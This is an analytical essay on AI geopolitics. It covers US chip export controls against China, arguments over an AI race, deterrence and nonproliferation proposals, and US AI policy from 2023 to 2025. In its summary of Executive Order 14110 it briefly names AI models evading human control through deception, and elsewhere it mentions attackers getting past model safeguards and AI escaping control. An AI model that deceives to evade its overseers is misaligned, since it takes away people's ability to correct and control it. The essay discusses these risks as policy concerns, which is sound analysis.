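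If China could get millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both China and the United States. If it couldn't, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

His figure allows a rough estimate of how long a shortage of chips would delay a country. Suppose two countries have equally good methods, and the computing needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year. A country with *k* times less computing then reaches each level log *k* / log 4 years later. A fourfold shortage delays it by one year, and a 16-fold shortage by the two years that Aschenbrenner wants. If both countries also double their computing every year, the 16-fold shortage causes a delay of only 16 months. The delay is useful if the leader uses it for something like safety work or fixing software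 flaws. It settles the contest only if Amodei is right that a temporary lead can become a durable one.

The estimate also assumes that China doesn't steal or copy anything. Aschenbrenner thought that American methods might soon be equivalent to a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power, but that the labs guarded them so poorly that China could steal them. A stolen tenfold improvement would cancel a tenfold shortage of chips. He praised the chip controls, but called most urgently for better security at the labs. China could also make up for missing chips through distillation.

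The two men also disagreed about how well China could do without American chips. Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese chips were only about two to three times worse value than Nvidia's, and that the scarcest input for the largest data centres would be electricity. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Amodei thought that Chinese chips would not be competitive soon and that China might not be able to make enough of them. Aschenbrenner also called the number China could make a critical open question, so the disagreement is partly about factory output, which analysts can check.

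In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek raised doubts about the case for export controls when it released models close to America's best in some respects at a lower reported cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers with little computing power were finding ways to use it efficiently.

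Amodei replied that DeepSeek's low training cost fit the usual decline in costs. DeepSeek said it had spent about $6 million training its V3 model. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was seven to ten months older and still better at some tasks. If costs fall fourfold in a year, and V3 was about a factor of two behind the American models, an eightfold saving would have been normal. DeepSeek also reportedly owned around 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion. Some were types that Washington had not yet banned, others had probably arrived before a ban, and some had probably been smuggled. Amodei argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but not $100 billion worth.

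This is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek had made chips unimportant. It is less convincing on whether controls encourage efficiency. Amodei says the controls were not the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations, because the company was not much shorter of chips than its American competitors. But he wanted controls that would make Chinese companies much shorter of chips, and DeepSeek's experience can't show how they would respond to such a shortage.

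### Whether to deny China chips or sell them

Other people who want America to beat China would sell China chips. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and standards. He argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Transformer reports that Nvidia, which would sell the chips, called export controls "misguided". It also reports that other officials doubted that AI was close to matching or outperforming people at most mental tasks, a level known as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

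The disagreement depends heavily on timing. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough within two years will want China to have as few chips as possible until then, and won't much care whether it has a strong chip industry in ten years. Someone who expects decades of ordinary commercial competition will care a great deal about that industry and want the revenue and influence that come from supplying the world.

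Selling chips to China also has a weakness. Dependence gives America leverage only if America can threaten to stop the sales, and after several rounds of controls China knows that it can. Beijing therefore has a reason to develop its own chips whether or not Nvidia's are available, although Chinese companies may be slower to buy domestic chips if they have a choice. A government that names China as the adversary could decide either to withhold chips or to sell them, so predicting its policy also requires knowing how soon it expects AGI.

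### The race as a self-fulfilling prophecy

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected early to this way of talking in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that the language of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes caution look like losing and discourages cooperation. If a race does begin, developers may cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict rises. Winning is dangerous too, since it could concentrate power in whichever group controls the technology.

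Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made the stronger claim that the race to decisive strategic advantage is a "dangerous fiction" that could come true because people believe it. If American leaders say they are racing for permanent dominance, Chinese leaders have to plan for that, and their safest plan may be to race as well. In the assurance game, this happens when each side trusts the other too little for restraint to be its best choice. Transformer gives a small example. In the summer of 2025, the White House published an AI plan whose first line described a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

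Other critics doubt that an American victory would be safe. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that Amodei's strategy is against America's security interests, because nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so the winner could lose control of it. The magazine *Current Affairs* objects to Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points to the conduct of the current American government. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist crushing opposition, but he hopes that America's constitutional tradition will hold.

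In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Kerry McInerney argues that American talk of an AI arms race revives old anti-Chinese imagery, in which an Asian horde threatens Western civilisation. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, found similar language after DeepSeek's success, when a senior executive at Palantir, a defence software company, told analysts that "we are at war with China". Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak, in *China in Global Tech Discourse*, complain that such accounts treat China as a single actor and ignore the lively Chinese debate over facial recognition and the Chinese gig workers who protest about their conditions.

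Defenders can reply that they are criticising a government, and that many of its victims are Chinese. Aschenbrenner cites the detention of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of a free Hong Kong. Amodei says he doesn't see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, only as people beholden to an authoritarian state. The distinction between a government and its people is fair, but Aschenbrenner doesn't always keep to it. His list of possible weapons includes a germ that would spare only Han Chinese, and he offers no evidence that the Chinese government wants one. A warning in racist language can still be true, but the language makes it harder to notice which people in China might be useful partners.

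### What China wants and what it can do

Much of the critics' case depends on evidence about China's intentions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, its leaders had not made it a national priority, and there was no sign of a giant state project. The government mainly wanted to spread AI through the economy. It also proposed an AI security oversight system in 2024 and supported the launch of a Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes in February 2025.

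Evidence from 2026 also mostly suggests that China has no serious state project to build AGI. China's national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. China's five-year plan, released in March, says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. Transformer also compares the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. That comparison is less informative because it leaves out large Chinese companies such as Alibaba, which can pay for AI out of their own revenue.

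China's abilities are harder to dismiss. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are only months behind the American frontier. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and the government has aimed since 2017 to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. State-linked hackers already use AI. Aschenbrenner thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, and he wanted a lead of two years. The current gap is longer than two months but well short of two years.

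He could also reply that he never said China was already racing, only what would happen "if and when" the Party woke up to AGI, and that he expected American progress to prompt this. Intentions can change faster than a country can build power stations and chip factories, so a cautious government will plan for what a rival could do. But if American progress sets China racing, speeding up that progress brings the race closer, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh describes.

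The evidence about AGI also has little bearing on the NSCAI's warning. The commission feared that China would build the most productive economy by using AI widely, which is close to the aim of the AI+ Initiative. A government also doesn't need AGI to watch its citizens more closely or improve its weapons. The evidence on Chinese policy therefore counts most against the claim that China will seize superintelligence first, on which the most drastic proposals rest. If Beijing did change course, outsiders would probably see it gathering chips, power and researchers into one large project.

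## Naming both adversaries, or neither

A government that found such a project could also threaten to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend this threat against rival states and different remedies against terrorists. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI company Scale.

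They choose a remedy for each adversary based on what it responds to. A superpower's government wants to survive, so threats can change its intentions. Terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they call "rogue actors", are less predictable, so the aim is to limit what these actors can do.

### Deterrence for states, nonproliferation for terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues call the threat that should deter rival states Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tried to build superintelligence alone would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would have good reason to sabotage the project first. They could start by spying, then covertly disrupt a training run, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. If every superpower knows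 this, none should try for a monopoly. Aschenbrenner's plan was to win first and negotiate later, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would not wait for the result. They want the United States to compete by making its own chips and drones and attracting foreign scientists.

The threat works only if each side can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial work. The plan therefore includes inspections and a ladder of escalation that both sides understand.

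Compute security is one of three measures governments would use against terrorists, and it means treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence recording which chips went to whom, buyers would report resales, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also calculate which country it was in by timing signals from several known points, then switch itself off if it had been moved across a border without permission.

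Information security means stopping thieves and employees from leaking a model's trained parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues want protection good enough to defeat well-funded terrorists and insiders, but not a superpower's spies. Keeping such spies out could take years and would drive away much of the industry's staff, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry more about a public leak than a Chinese theft, because terrorists are far more likely than China to make a biological weapon. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted security that would keep out a superpower's spies.

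The third lever, AI security, covers safeguards on models in use, such as training them to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and checking customers. An attacker has to get past every layer, so if four layers each stopped 80% of attempts independently, one attempt in 625 would succeed. Real layers are less independent, because a well-disguised request may fool several at once. An attacker can also keep trying. Hendrycks and colleagues would also presume developers partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm, and they want an international ban on publishing models as capable as an expert virologist.

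### Individuals who destroy and states that dominate

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei also proposes separate remedies for each adversary. He imagines powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A terrorist might rent a few of the geniuses to cause destruction, while a dictator might own the whole country and use it to seize power. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay was more worth reading for its remedies than for its warnings.

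The argument behind the warning about individuals is that people skilled enough to release a plague usually have a career, a stable personality and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill, which AI could give them. Amodei reports that Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas.

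He takes seriously the objection that few people would use this ability. A biological attack takes months, may infect the attacker and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He answers that only one person among millions needs to have the motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people have the ability and each has a one in 100 million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is about 10% a year, or 39% over five years. If only 10,000 people have the ability, the five-year chance is 0.05%. Keeping the ability scarce therefore matters even if almost nobody wants to use it.

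Anthropic uses a filter that blocks answers related to biological weapons. In some models, it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running them. Amodei worries that competitors will drop such filters to save money, so he wants transparency laws first and perhaps, soon, specific rules on biological weapons. He is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI but makes an exception here, because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks.

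He is more worried about the seizure of power, where he keeps to his entente strategy of denying China chips and seeking military superiority. China's ruling party comes first on his list of dangerous actors, but democracies with advanced AI come second and AI companies, including his own, come fourth. He would therefore ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. Most warnings about rival states leave out the possibility that the speaker's own government could also be an adversary.

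### Where the remedies help each other and where they collide

Tracking chips helps against both adversaries. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and smuggles them to China. The records used to track chips would expose this smuggling, and would also expose a shipment to a terrorist group. Nonproliferation also protects deterrence, since threats of sabotage do little to deter extremists who have acquired a large stock of chips.

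But tracking chips works much better against states, because training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of chips, while someone who has downloaded a finished model may need only a handful. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Toner calls export controls useless for stopping people from stacking eight chips in a basement. She sees more promise in using location features to verify agreements between the United States and China. If she is right, chip tracking, the first measure against terrorists, is mainly useful for dealing with China.

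The remedies conflict when the United States needs China's help. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will guard its own chips if the United States treats chips like fissile material. Their precedent is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure Russian uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the United States is trying to keep China short of chips, which it was not trying to do with Russia and uranium. The records that would reassure Washington about terrorists would also show how many chips China had and where they were. Beijing could reasonably see a chip that needs regular permission from its American maker as a foreign off switch. That would give it another reason to develop Chinese chips, which Washington can't track.

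Amodei's combination is easier to defend, because two countries can agree to keep biological weapons from terrorists without exchanging any computer chips. The treaties against biological weapons, which he cites as a precedent, have a mixed record. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. But the convention required governments to give up their own weapons, which is harder than agreeing not to arm terrorists.

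Open-weight models bring the conflict back. The best ones are Chinese, so a ban on releasing models with expert-level virology skills would fall largely on Chinese companies that are already short of American chips. In the game between two states, the side that a ban hurts more also has more to gain by staying lax.

Sabotage can also make it hard to tell who the adversary is. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks that leave few traces, because these do less diplomatic damage. But if a Chinese training run failed without explanation, the Chinese government might not know whether to blame the United States, a criminal gang or a bug. Chan's emergency channel is meant for such moments, but it's of little use if the government on the other end has a policy of secret sabotage.

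### The adaptation buffer

The second position focuses more on when a dangerous capability will become common than on who will have it. Toner defines the "adaptation buffer" as the time between when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it spreads to everyone else. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between tracking the most advanced models and tracking every model above a fixed level of capability. Governments can follow the frontier by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with a particular attack, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large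 plot of land. Permanent nonproliferation would become more invasive and less effective every year.

The length of the buffer depends heavily on the adversary. Suppose a capability first costs $100 million to train, about what Bengio said a large model cost in 2023, and the cost falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025. An attacker with a budget of *B* dollars then waits log(100,000,000/*B*) / log 4 years. That is 3.3 years for a gang with $1 million, 6.6 years for an individual with $10,000, and no wait for a government with $100 million. But once someone publishes an equivalent open-weight model, nobody else has to train one, so criminals and terrorists are more likely to wait six months to a year, which is how far open models trail closed ones.

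For example, suppose a company finds that its unreleased model can break into the software that runs water plants. It gives the model to the software's makers, who find and fix the flaws. Plant operators install the fixes during planned shutdowns or, if they can't, disconnect the controls from the internet. They also practise running the pumps by hand. By the time a similar model is available to download, many of the attacks it makes possible no longer work.

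Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme follow this plan. According to Just Security, Glasswing's partners include non-profit groups that secure open-source software. At least one unauthorised group got access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. A leak like this gives one attacker early access, but most attackers still have to wait.

Toner would lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying public releases and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, though forecasting may be difficult. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says that reports of flaws found by AI were in the single or double digits through most of 2025. One Anthropic model found over 500 flaws in February 2026, and within months Mythos had found thousands. Anyone planning in late 2025 would probably have expected this increase to take longer.

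Observers disagree about how much time remained after that. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* says that open models tend to match closed ones faster on benchmarks than on varied, independent work, which suggests scores alone make the remaining time look too short. However, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, Uren (2026) understood the Five Eyes agencies to believe that nobody could keep powerful hacking abilities in benign hands any longer. If the agencies did believe this, they had reason to recommend patching without naming an adversary.

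### Resilience and slow institutions

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* had already contrasted this approach with the usual one of controlling how companies develop and release models in May 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further, calling resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and saying it must become central. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences beyond nonproliferation and training models to behave well. The piece announces a new research organisation, and it offers an agenda more than evidence that resilience works.

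Kapoor and colleagues also think that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does, and that this limits how fast AI transforms society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. Such caution is sensible, but it slows defenders down. A hospital has to test a new security system before relying on it, while a ransomware gang can try a new model the day it comes out and lose nothing if it fails. Kapoor and colleagues at least recognise this difficulty, since they want to reform institutions as well as protect them.

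In biology, much of the preparation works against any attacker and natural outbreaks. Toner suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for disease and developing vaccines that work against many viruses, though she says she is no expert and offers these only as a sketch. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) adds attribution, or working out who was responsible, which it treats as a deterrent. The adversary matters for attribution because governments are easier to deter than lone attackers.

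Resilience helps less against the seizure of power. Amodei argues that defending against an autocracy's drones and hackers would require AI as powerful as the autocracy's own, so defence would depend on the balance of power. A well-prepared America would also do little for people under surveillance in China. Toner accepts part of this limit, since she applies her argument only to fixed capabilities, not to the contest at the frontier.

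### What fear of an adversary can excuse

Some critics think warnings about both adversaries serve the interests of the people who give them. Fear of terrorists and criminals can be used to justify secrecy. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricting advanced models could concentrate power and draw money and attention away from upgrading vulnerable systems. An Indian commentary, *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, says that American companies and officials compare models to nuclear weapons hoping to shut out Chinese and Indian competitors. It also warns that Washington could cut off any country that relied on American models for its cyber defence. The Commerce Department's licensing order of June 2026 shows that this worry is realistic.

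Toner suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation are at least as worried about AI escaping human control as about terrorists, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. The audience then hears a case for permanent restrictions, when the speaker may only want a year or two of delay.

Fear of a rival state can be used to justify weaker rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety oversight to win a race. Supporters expect this to bring a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security, and the paper disputes all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which suggests that a lead would not last. Clear rules can help companies innovate by reducing uncertainty. Abandoning model testing, DNA screening and liability rules would also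 make it easier for small groups to obtain biological weapons, so a policy that names only China as the adversary could make terrorism more likely.

His last point is the most persuasive. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could reply to the first that even a lead of a few months would be decisive. Much of the research behind his second point concerns environmental rules and may not apply well to AI. Fear of China also doesn't have to lead to deregulation, since Amodei wants both chip controls and transparency laws.

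Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a similar complaint about military AI. Even during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure risks and public institutions should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety groups now decide which risks to accept themselves, citing a race with China and speculative threats to human existence. This could produce unreliable military systems that China can exploit.

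These objections are good reasons for independent testing and published rules, but they don't show that the threats are invented. The Indian commentary itself accepts that most of the security concern about language models is justified.

### Attacks that leave no time to adapt

People who want to restrict access answer the case for resilience by pointing out that a virus spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, make vaccines and treat huge numbers of people. Amodei expects much of the damage to come before defenders can respond, so he regards safeguards on models as the main protection for now. Hendrycks and colleagues add that many viruses still have no cure. They are also pessimistic about infrastructure, because some plants can't stop running to install a fix, some software comes from companies that no longer exist, and a damaged power transformer can take years to replace.

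Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several new threats could also arrive within a few years, during an economic or political crisis.

Having time also does not mean that governments will use it. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. In January 2026 the United States still had no federal requirement to screen such orders, although supporters of restriction and supporters of resilience both want one.

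However, defenders can start before an attack and without knowing which pathogen is coming, because masks and air disinfection work against many. Amodei himself thinks attacks probably won't start as soon as they become widely possible, which would give defenders more time. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, thinks there is still time to build several layers of defence, even though scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses.

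Hendrycks and colleagues offer a rule that applies whoever the adversary is. A technology that mainly helps defenders should spread widely, while one that mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe should not. This favours long delays before releasing models that could help someone make a plague. The answer is less clear for hacking, because Amodei thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up if they invest enough, while Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defenders can protect old infrastructure. In either case, withholding a model does little against a superpower, which can build its own.

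## The United States, 2023 to 2025

The United States has tried to slow China, a rival superpower, by withholding chips. The Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced ones in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and nine months before Amodei warned senators about biological weapons.

These dates don't fit easily with a common account of American AI policy, in which officials first worried about terrorists and then turned their attention to China. Paul Triolo, who analyses Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that an early interest in preventing misuse in general "morphed into a focus on China", a change he traces to 2021 and 2022. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from a think tank that favours light regulation, places a similar change in Congress between 2023 and 2025.

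In the main documents of the period, officials justified chip policy from the beginning by pointing to China, and much of their policy on AI models by pointing to people without a state's resources. Both concerns lasted throughout the period, but in 2025 the government put much more emphasis on China and dropped most of its requirements for American companies.

### Chip rules written against an army

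The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the 2022 rules. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau's head, Alan Estevez, promised to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". The bureau feared that China would use advanced chips to design weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. It therefore required exporters to get licences to sell China these chips or the tools to make them, and it would normally refuse a licence for tools going to the more advanced Chinese-owned factories.

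The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules on chip exports on October 17, 2023. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old limit on total performance or a new limit on performance for its size, which was meant to stop designers from working around the old one. Chinese companies could no longer buy restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries without a licence. The bureau would normally refuse licences for all 22 countries under an American arms embargo.

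The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), justifies the controls on the grounds that China wanted to use AI models trained on these chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Companies had complained that the 2022 rules came too suddenly. The bureau replied that six months' notice would have given buyers in China time to stockpile parts.

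The bureau exempted chips for consumer products and asked only for notice before exports of a few high-end gaming chips. These exceptions make sense if the adversary is a government that needs tens of thousands of chips, but they would leave a large gap in a rule aimed at someone who wanted to run a downloaded model at home.

### Executive Order 14110 and the non-expert

Less than two weeks later, the same administration described a very different attacker. In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden told Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such a risk:

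- making it substantially easier for "non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

The first example concerns whether a model helps non-experts, which is help that a government with its own weapons scientists does not need. The second applies to states as well as gangs, and the third isn't about misuse. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because attackers can sometimes get round them.

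The order required companies to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their models' results in safety tests. Until the government's standards agency wrote its guidance on testing, companies also had to report any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain "by non-state actors". This is the order's clearest reference to a specific adversary.

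The reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the general threshold. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, so officials were prepared to look at much smaller models if the danger was a pathogen.

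Biden also told the agencies that fund biological research to make their grantees buy DNA only from suppliers that followed a new framework for screening orders. This put pressure on suppliers without a new law, but it did not apply to private buyers.

Biden's executive order also addressed rival states. It required officials to prepare a memorandum on how adversaries might use AI and to write rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. But the order's section on safety and security never mentions China, and elsewhere in the order Biden promised to promote AI safety with other countries, "including our competitors". That left room for working with China, even though his chip rules targeted it.

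The measures against non-state actors were fairly mild in practice. Commerce proposed permanent rules on company reports and foreign cloud customers, but finished neither before Biden left office. The order asked only for a consultation on open-weight models, and Commerce concluded in July 2024 that it should monitor but not yet restrict them.

### A safety bill with "dominance" in its name

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent, proposed to go further. Their letter, released by Senator Jack Reed (2024), outlined a framework that would require developers of the most advanced future models to guard against helping anyone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. A federal body would oversee the developers, and the framework would serve as a basis for international coordination. The proposal focused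 on the weapons rather than on who might use them, and its main remedy was oversight of American companies. But *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* also included a promise that American industry would keep its advantage over foreign rivals.

Most of Congress was less interested. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported in June that a bipartisan Senate report had largely sidestepped the threat AI might pose to humanity. Romney complained that no regulatory action had yet been taken to restrict the most dangerous uses.

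In December 2024 the senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, turned their framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. According to Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, it would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, partly to help companies defend their models against misuse by foreign adversaries. The dangers were much the same as in April, with radiological weapons added, and the remedy was still federal oversight of developers. The sponsors had apparently decided that a safety bill would win more support if presented as a way to beat foreign rivals. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

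### Both adversaries in Biden's last months

In October 2024 the White House published the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Biden had ordered in 2023. It covered both terrorists and rival states. According to Lawfare, the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce office set up after Executive Order 14110, would arrange voluntary tests of models before their release. The tests would look for dangers from hacking, biology, chemical weapons and systems acting on their own. The National Security Agency would handle cyber threats, the Energy Department nuclear ones, and the Department of Homeland Security chemical and biological ones.

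The memorandum also made gathering intelligence on foreign competitors' operations against the American AI industry a top priority for US spy agencies, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). The agencies would share what they learned with AI companies to help them protect themselves. Tech Policy Press' *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests* quotes a warning that moving too slowly risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, an expert thought the government could help AI companies because it knew more than they did about threats from both states and terrorists.

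In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration issued the diffusion rule, which extended the chip controls to most of the world. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, China and other embargoed countries could buy hardly any, and most other countries faced limits on how many they could import. The administration wanted to stop China from obtaining or using chips through third countries. The rule also required licences to export the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models.

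The diffusion rule exempted open-weight models, which a rule aimed mainly at terrorists would probably have covered first. It protected models that their owners kept secret, and a rival state is better placed than a terrorist to steal those. The White House warned that AI in the wrong hands could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, but it said that hostile countries were the ones already misusing AI.

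Two days after issuing the rule, Biden called for AI safeguards in his farewell address and demanded that America, not China, lead the world in AI, as Abiri recounts. So a Democratic president was already naming China in his main public warning about AI before Donald Trump took office.

### Trump's first six months

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement (White House, 2025) that told officials to review everything done under the old order and write an action plan. The new order's stated goal was to "sustain and enhance" America's global dominance in AI.

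That February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. R Street quotes his warning that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The adversaries in his speech were authoritarian regimes that used AI for surveillance, propaganda and military power. He warned other governments against buying cheap technology from these regimes, evidently meaning China. He urged European governments to regulate less and buy American technology.

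In May the administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply. Many governments and chip companies had objected to the limits on friendly countries, and the new administration wanted to sell American technology to those countries.

The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, but its work changed less than the new name suggested. The Commerce Department kept the institute's voluntary tests for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and also asked it to examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and malign influence. This new work was mostly about China. In September CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones. R Street saw the change of name as a move from restricting AI to promoting it, and Commerce Secretary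 Howard Lutnick did say that past governments had used national security as a pretext for regulation.

The AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", followed in July. It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, more American exports and tighter enforcement of chip controls. It also called on the government to oppose Chinese influence in international bodies that set rules for AI. But its biosecurity section warned that AI could help malicious actors make dangerous pathogens. Like Biden, Trump's officials proposed that institutions with federal research money should buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and customers. They also wanted CAISI to keep testing whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

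The plan encouraged open-weight models so that foreign companies would build on American models instead of Chinese ones. That is a reasonable response to a commercial rival, but it makes the plan's concern about malicious actors harder to act on, because these models are also available to terrorists.

### Which warnings became binding rules

Official documents can mention two adversaries without treating them equally. It helps to compare what each one required.

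| Document | Adversary mainly in view | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rules, 2022 and 2023 | China's government and armed forces | Exporters needed licences, which Commerce would often refuse |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Non-experts and non-state actors | Developers of the largest models had to report to the government |
| Senators' framework, April 2024 | Anyone seeking four kinds of weapon | Nothing, because Congress never passed it |
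| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Both | Agencies had duties, but testing was voluntary for companies |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | China, including through third countries | Licences and import limits, which Commerce dropped before they applied |
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | Authoritarian regimes | Nothing |
| Renaming of the AI Safety Institute, June 2025 | Both, with more work on China | Nothing new of companies |
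| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | China first, then malicious actors | Agencies had tasks, but most needed further action |

Even in 2023, the government's strongest legal measures were aimed at China rather than at terrorists. The chip export rules could cost an American company billions of dollars in sales. The government required at most a report from model developers, and it could not block a release based on that report. Warnings about terrorists were common at the hearings, but Congress passed no law requiring companies to act on them.

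In 2025, the new administration continued to name malicious actors but asked less of the people who might supply them. Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the reporting duty, and nothing compulsory replaced it. The DNA proposal survived in the action plan, but only as a proposal.

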